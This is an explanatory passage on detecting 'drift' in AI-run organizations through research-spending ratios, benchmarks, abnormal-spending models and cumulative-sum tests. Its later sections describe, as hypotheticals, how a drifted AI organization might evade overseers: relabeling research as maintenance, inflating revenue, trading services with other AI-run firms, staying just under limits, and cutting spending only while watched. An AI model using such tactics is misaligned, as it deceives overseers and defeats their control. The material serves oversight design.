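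AI's part in the research is growing, but the accounts don't measure it. Rijo reports that Anthropic added a warning to its amended filing that the company may soon meet its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Even if it does, a rise in research spending could reflect AI systems doing more of the work or people choosing to buy more research. Only records of who proposed and approved each project could distinguish these explanations.

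The four developers are also a poor sample. All are growing fast and spending investors' money, and none has reported losing control of its budget to AI systems. Their accounts show a range of ratios that human decisions can produce, but not what ratio would follow if an AI system's aims had drifted, because nobody has recorded such a case. None of the four has published a breakdown of its research compute into product training, exploratory research and internal use, which an overseer of an AI-run organization would need most.

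## Choosing a benchmark and testing a departure from it

No other industry's research intensity fits an AI-run organization well enough to serve as its only benchmark. The organization's own past ratios usually fit better, because they come from the same business and accounts, but they can't show whether the ratio was too high from the start. An overseer needs both comparisons, as well as a test that adds up small changes over several years.

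### Criteria for a benchmark

A benchmark for an AI organization should come from organizations growing about as fast, because rapid growth can justify spending a much larger share of revenue on research. The benchmark should also define research spending the same way, since a ratio that includes contract research, acquired drugs or everyday use of AI can't be compared with one that leaves them out.

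The benchmark companies should fund their research from a similar source to the AI organization's. Investors may fund research spending that exceeds revenue for years, but a firm that pays for research out of its sales can't sustain that. The benchmark companies' research should also improve the same kind of thing. Most industrial research improves what a company sells or how it makes it, while an AI-run organization can also improve the system that makes its decisions. A human-run company's research budget includes almost nothing comparable, since training its managers does not count as research.

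The table applies these criteria to an AI-run organization that, like the freight broker, sells something other than AI and pays for research from its sales.

| Benchmark | Research intensity | Growth | Items counted | Source of funds | What the research improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 17.8% | Usually modest | Acquisitions can double a firm's ratio for a year | Mostly sales | Products |
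| Chips | 25.8% | Follows product cycles | Surveys and company accounts differ widely | Mostly sales | Products |
| Software | 14.6% | Usually moderate | Some development costs become assets | Mostly sales | Products and some internal tools |
| Defense (aerospace) | 4.1% own-funded, 10.2% in total | Usually modest | Customers' research needs separating | Mostly government customers | Products |
| Clinical-stage biotechnology | Often above 100% | Revenue is irregular | Research is most of the budget | Investors and partners | A future product |
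| AI developers | 60% to over 600% | Very fast | Includes internal use of AI | Investors, and increasingly customers | Products and the systems that help do the research |
| Own history | Its own past ratios | Same business, though growth can change | The same, unless accounting rules change | Usually the same | The same |

The drug, chip and software ratios suit AI-run organizations in those industries and few others. The drug ratio does not apply to a freight broker, which has no patents to protect high prices. The software ratio is right only if customers pay for software, even though an AI-run organization works largely through code.

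The defense industry is more useful for its method than for its R&D intensity figure. An overseer of any organization that does contract work should separate commissioned research from self-chosen research before making a comparison. Clinical-stage biotechnology is a suitable benchmark for an AI-run organization that has nothing to sell yet, provided the comparison uses R&D as a share of operating expense.

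AI developers are the only group that spends mostly on computing power and whose research improves systems like the one that would run the organization. But only four of them have usable figures, and such figures go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's fast-falling ratio shows. An overseer of an AI-run company that builds and sells models could use these figures if they were less than about six months old. For an AI-run freight broker, they would make almost any amount of spending on self-improvement look modest.

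The organization's own history meets most of the criteria, but if the organization had already drifted when the record began, the drift becomes part of what counts as normal. Replacing researchers with AI systems also makes spending before and after the change hard to compare, because costs shift from salaries to computing power. The baseline should therefore start after the change, and people should check the research budget line by line while setting the baseline.

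The best combination is to use the organization's own history to detect change and to use companies in the same line of business to judge its starting level. The line of business should be based on what customers pay for, because that is harder for the organization to change through its own research choices.

### Predicting what a firm should spend

Comparing a firm with its industry's median ignores every characteristic of the firm except its industry. Accounting researchers instead use a statistical model to predict what a firm of its size and sales would normally spend on research. They call the gap between actual and predicted spending "abnormal research spending".

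The method was developed to catch managers who cut research to report a higher profit. Companies usually record research as an expense immediately, so canceling a project that would have cost $10 million that year adds $10 million to the year's profit before tax, while any harm shows up years later.

The standard model comes from Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*. He used 21,758 yearly observations of 4,252 American companies from 1987 to 2001. He studied discretionary expenses, meaning research, advertising, and selling and administrative costs together, and also ran the model for research alone. For each industry in each year with at least 15 companies, he estimated:

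spending ÷ assets = α₀ + α₁ × (1 ÷ assets) + β × (last year's sales ÷ assets) + residual

Assets are the company's total assets at the start of the year. The first three terms on the right give the prediction, and the residual is the abnormal part. For discretionary expenses, the average estimates were 0.152 for α₀, 2.75 for α₁ and 0.160 for β. A company with starting assets of $1,000 million and prior-year sales of $1,200 million would therefore have predicted expenses of about $347 million. If it spent $300 million, its residual would be −$47 million, or −4.7 percent of assets.

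The model uses last year's sales because a manager can't change them with discounts this year, which also matters to an overseer. Discounts could raise this year's sales and make ordinary spending look low by comparison.

Residuals add up to zero within an industry, so some firms will always look as if they spent too little. To test whether the residuals meant anything, Roychowdhury looked for firms with a reason to cut spending. He chose 503 observations in which a company reported a profit of less than 0.5 percent of its assets, reasoning that many of them would otherwise have made a loss. Their discretionary expenses were lower than other firms' by 5.9 percent of assets, after adjusting for size, growth prospects and profit. For research alone, the shortfall was 0.8 percent of assets, and the evidence for it was weaker.

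The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the comparison group. When he compared the same firms only with others whose profits or losses were below 7.5 percent of assets, the shortfall in discretionary expenses shrank from 5.9 to 1.8 percent.

Gunny (2010), in *The Relation Between Earnings Management Using Real Activities Manipulation and Future Performance*, studied how companies performed after they appeared to cut research or other spending to raise their income. Her model for research spending adds the firm's market value, internally generated funds and previous year's research spending. She found that firms that used such cuts to just avoid a loss later performed better than expected. In her data, a departure from the predicted figure was therefore not a sign of harm, even where managers had probably caused it on purpose.

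### How often the models are wrong

The model for discretionary expenses explained 38 percent of the variance on average. The typical residual is therefore about 79 percent as large as the original differences between firms, and most of the spending measured as abnormal could be ordinary variation between firms.

*Measuring Real Activity Management* (Cohen, Pandit and colleagues, 2020) tested the usual models on random samples of firms. A sound test at the 5 percent level should find abnormal activity in about 5 percent of such samples, but these models found it far more often. The problem was worst for firms with extreme performance or other extreme characteristics, and the first AI-run organizations may well be such firms.

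Matching each firm with another that has similar performance and comparing their residuals usually brings the test's error rate closer to 5 percent. In some settings, though, it makes the test too cautious, so the test could miss real cases. The method also requires a supply of similar firms, which an overseer of the first AI-run organizations would not have.

If drift is rare, most flags would be false alarms even if the test's false positive rate really were 5 percent. For example, if 10 of 1,000 AI-run organizations have drifted, a test that catches 8 of them would also flag about 50 of the other 990, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. If the false positive rate were 15 percent, about one flag in twenty would be correct. The 1 percent rate of drift is made up for this example, since nobody has measured the real rate.

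### Looking for excess instead of cuts

An overseer worried about drift would look for residuals that are too high. This changes more than the sign.

Research intensity has a long tail of high spenders. If it followed a bell curve, 2.3 percent of firms would be more than two standard deviations above the average. In the skewed distribution in the example below, the share is 4.2 percent, so a rule based on the bell curve would produce almost twice as many false alarms as expected. Using the logarithm of research intensity largely removes the problem.

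Legitimate reasons for high spending also differ from those for low spending. A firm that is young or expects to grow will appear to overspend in a model based on past sales. Duong and Pescetto, in *Overvaluation and earnings management*, find that firms with moderately overvalued shares tend to report higher discretionary expenses, possibly because a high share price makes it easier to raise money for new projects. An AI-run organization with enthusiastic investors could therefore have a high residual without any drift. Adding the next year's sales to the model would show whether growth followed the spending, but only a year later.

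A manager who cuts research to reach a profit target has reason to restore it the following year, so last year's spending is a good guide to what is normal. But when spending drifts over several years, a model that includes last year's spending treats the past drift as normal. For example, if a firm's R&D intensity is usually 30 percent and the model predicts that 95 percent of any gap from that level will remain the next year, it predicts 37.6 percent after a year at 38 percent. If the firm instead rises to 40 percent, the residual is only 2.4 points, although its R&D intensity is 10 points above the usual level.

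Excess R&D spending also lacks a marker like the small profits that Roychowdhury used to identify suspect firms. A large cash balance might serve as one under Jensen's argument, but successful organizations accumulate cash too. Without a reliable marker, nobody can check whether a high residual occurs with drift more often than by chance.

### A worked test

A hypothetical AI-run software company has spent an average of 30 percent of its revenue on research, with a year-to-year standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The median among its peers is 15 percent. The natural logarithms of the peers' ratios are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8, so about two-thirds of peers spend between 6.7 and 33 percent.

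To find the company's position among its peers, an overseer takes the logarithm of its ratio divided by the median, and divides the result by 0.8:

ln(30 ÷ 15) ÷ 0.8 = 0.87

A company that spends twice the median of 15 percent is 0.87 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve on a log scale, which puts it at the 81st percentile. That is unremarkable, because the 95th percentile is 15 × e^(1.645 × 0.8), or about 56 percent. If the company's ratio rose to 40 percent, it would still be only at the 89th percentile.

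The result depends on the assumed dispersion. The quartiles of the ten large chip companies compared earlier imply a log standard deviation of about 0.5. The average and median in Coad's data, which cover all industries, imply about 1.2.

| Log standard deviation | Position of 30% | Position of 40% | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92nd percentile | 98th percentile | 34% |
| 0.8 | 81st percentile | 89th percentile | 56% |
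| 1.2 | 72nd percentile | 79th percentile | 108% |

An overseer would flag a ratio of 40 percent if they compared it with a narrow group of large companies, but not if they compared it with a broad group. The overseer should therefore choose the group before looking at the company's ratio.

Comparing the company with its own history gives a clearer answer. A rise from 30 to 40 percent is 3.3 standard deviations. If yearly variation follows a bell curve, chance alone would produce a ratio that high about once in 2,300 years. This assumes the overseer knows the true average and standard deviation. If both are estimated from ten years of accounts, the odds are about 1 in 180 for any one year, and with five years they are about 1 in 50. The rise is still worth asking about, but a young organization's history is weaker evidence than it appears.

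### Adding up small changes

A slow rise is harder to catch. If the ratio rises by 2 points a year, each change is smaller than the normal variation of 3 points, so an overseer who compares each year only with the last would not notice the trend. After five years the ratio would be 40 percent, the same level that stood out when the company reached it in one jump.

The cumulative-sum test, which engineers use to spot machines that are slowly going out of adjustment, adds up the gaps from a fixed baseline:

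new sum = old sum + (this year's ratio − baseline) − allowance

If the result is negative, the sum resets to zero. The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up. The allowance is commonly set at half a standard deviation (1.5 points here) and the limit at four standard deviations (12 points).

| Year | Research intensity | Change from the year before | Gap from 30% | Gap minus allowance | Running sum |
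|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 34% | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 36% | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 38% | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 40% | 2 | 10 | 8.5 | 22.5 |

The cumulative sum passes 12 in the fourth year. A simpler rule, which flags any single year more than three standard deviations above the baseline, would flag the company in the fifth year, when its ratio exceeds 39 percent. The cumulative sum's advantage is larger when the rise is slower. At 1 point a year, the pace at which the freight broker moved money into its scheduling model, the sum passes its limit in the sixth year and the simpler rule takes ten years. Comparison with peers would take 13 years to flag even the faster rise. These dates assume a smooth rise, and normal variation could move them by a year or more.

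The cumulative sum doesn't replace the simpler rule. A sudden jump to 40 percent adds only 8.5 points in its first year, which is under the limit, so an overseer who used only the cumulative sum would learn about it a year late.

The baseline has to stay fixed. If the overseer recalculated it every year as the average of the previous five years, a company whose R&D intensity rose by 2 points a year would always be 6 points above its baseline, and the simpler rule would never flag it.

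An accurate baseline matters as much as a fixed one. With these settings, a company with an accurate baseline and no drift would set off a false alarm about once in 340 years. If the overseer had estimated the company's average at 30 percent when it was really 31.5, false alarms would come about every 27 years. An estimate based on only five years of data would be at least 1.5 percentage points too low about one time in eight.

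The calculation also assumes that one year's variation in a research budget does not carry over into the next. In human-run firms it does, so the test would produce more false alarms for them than calculated. Nobody knows yet whether the variation would carry over in an AI-run organization.

### Where to set the limit

Neither the accounting studies nor Chan and colleagues' proposal for tracking automated AI research sets a research intensity above which an overseer should investigate an AI-run organization. A regulator or company may have set one in its own rules. But a limit based on evidence would require financial accounts from AI-run organizations that had drifted and from others that had not, and no AI-run organization has published any. The limits of 39 percent and 12 points are therefore illustrations of the tests, not recommendations.

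A published limit would also change behavior. Roychowdhury started from the well-known pattern that many more companies report small profits than small losses, which suggests that some managers adjust their accounts or operations to avoid a loss. If regulators announced a limit of 39 percent, some organizations would probably report 38. Overseers should therefore inspect some organizations at random, including ones with ordinary ratios, and look for clusters just below the limit.

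Outside scrutiny seems to help, since firms in the same data with more sophisticated investors did less of this. Debt had the opposite effect. Among the firms with tiny profits, those that owed money had discretionary expenses lower by a further 7.7 percent of assets. Borrowing may keep an organization from overspending, as Jensen argued, but it also gives it a stronger reason to make its accounts look good.

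### False alarms, relabeled spending and inflated revenue

Falling revenue can cause false alarms, as at Pfizer in 2023. An overseer can rule it out by running the same tests on research spending as a share of operating expense.

Organizations can also hide research under another name. *R&D Accounting, Earnings Management, and Investment Efficiency* (2023) studied British companies before and after new accounting rules required those that met certain conditions to record some research costs as an asset. Before the change, these companies cut research spending to reach profit targets. Afterwards, they lowered only the expense they reported. Companies that kept recording all research as an expense continued to cut spending.

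The same method would hide research spending above the baseline. If the software company has revenue of 1,000 and records 120 of its 400 of research as an asset, its ratio appears to be 28 percent instead of 40, which puts it below its baseline. This can be corrected by adding back the research recorded as an asset, as the European Scoreboard does, or by using cash payments.

Adding back assets doesn't help if the organization records self-improvement as maintenance or customer support. In that case, the overseer could compare budget lines over time. If research spending falls by 60 in the same year that maintenance spending rises by 60, the organization should explain what the extra maintenance was. An organization that runs on AI would also find it hard to disguise its total computing costs, because the supplier charges the same amount however the organization labels the work.

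Relabeling can also inflate reported research spending. Shen (2013) notes that investors value research expenses more highly than other operating expenses, which gives companies a reason to record ordinary costs as research. An AI-run organization seeking investors might do this and appear to have drifted when it had only overstated its research spending. A baseline that includes such costs would also be too high, so real self-improvement spending could later go undetected.

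The other way to lower the ratio is to raise revenue without raising profit. If the software company buys 333 worth of other firms' products and resells them at cost, its revenue rises from 1,000 to 1,333, and its research spending of 400 falls from 40 percent of revenue to 30. Dividing research by gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of what the company sold, removes this effect.

Accounting rules can have the same result without any deception. A freight broker that collects 1,000 from shippers and pays 850 to truckers reports revenue of 1,000 if it counts as the seller of the transport, and 150 if it counts as an agent. Research spending of 50 is 5 percent of the larger figure and 33 percent of the smaller one. An overseer should check that the broker and its peers report revenue on the same basis, and that the broker has not changed its basis.

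Discounts and easy credit can also bring forward sales from the next year. This shows in the accounts, because the company collects less cash for each sale. Roychowdhury found that firms with tiny profits had operating cash flow lower than other firms' by 2 percent of assets, and production costs higher by 5 percent of assets. Dividing research spending by last year's revenue, or by cash received from customers, makes this tactic less useful.

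AI-run organizations might also buy from one another to raise both sides' revenue. If two of them each sell the other 500 worth of services they don't need, the ratio of R&D to revenue falls for both, though neither gains anything. Because cash changes hands, the overseer could not detect this from cash figures. The overseer would have to exclude sales to any customer that is also a large supplier, or ask what each side used the services for.

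### What to ask after a flag

A flag should lead to questions that start with the cheapest to answer:

1. Did research spending rise, or did revenue fall? The accounts alone answer this.
2. Did the organization change what it counts as research, buy another company's research or pay more for the same computing power? Machine-hours show whether it did more research or just paid more for it.
3. Who proposed the additional research, and who approved it? Work that a customer ordered and understood is less worrying than work the organization chose for itself.
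4. Does the research improve the product or the system that makes the decisions? If it improves both, the organization should estimate the split and explain its method.
5. Who has benefited? Faster deliveries or new customers are better evidence than higher scores on the organization's own tests.
6. What did the organization cut to pay for the research? Money taken from customer service or safety checks is a worse sign than money from higher profits.
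7. Did earlier forecasts used to justify research come true? A record of missed forecasts makes the next one less credible.
8. Does spending fall when the owners ask for less? Refusal or a new label for the same work would be stronger evidence of drift than any ratio.

The organization's AI systems would probably draft the answers, so the overseer should check them against records those systems can't alter, such as bank statements, suppliers' invoices and interviews with customers. Answers to the last question need particular care, because an organization that had drifted might cut its spending while someone was watching.

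Resetting the baseline after each good explanation can hide a large cumulative increase. If the software company justifies its rise to 38 percent and the overseer accepts 38 as the new baseline, the same steady rise will bring the ratio to 46 percent four years later, when the test flags it again. The ratio could double within 15 years even if every explanation were reasonable. The overseer should therefore keep the original baseline beside the revised one, along with a list of every accepted increase and the reason given for it.
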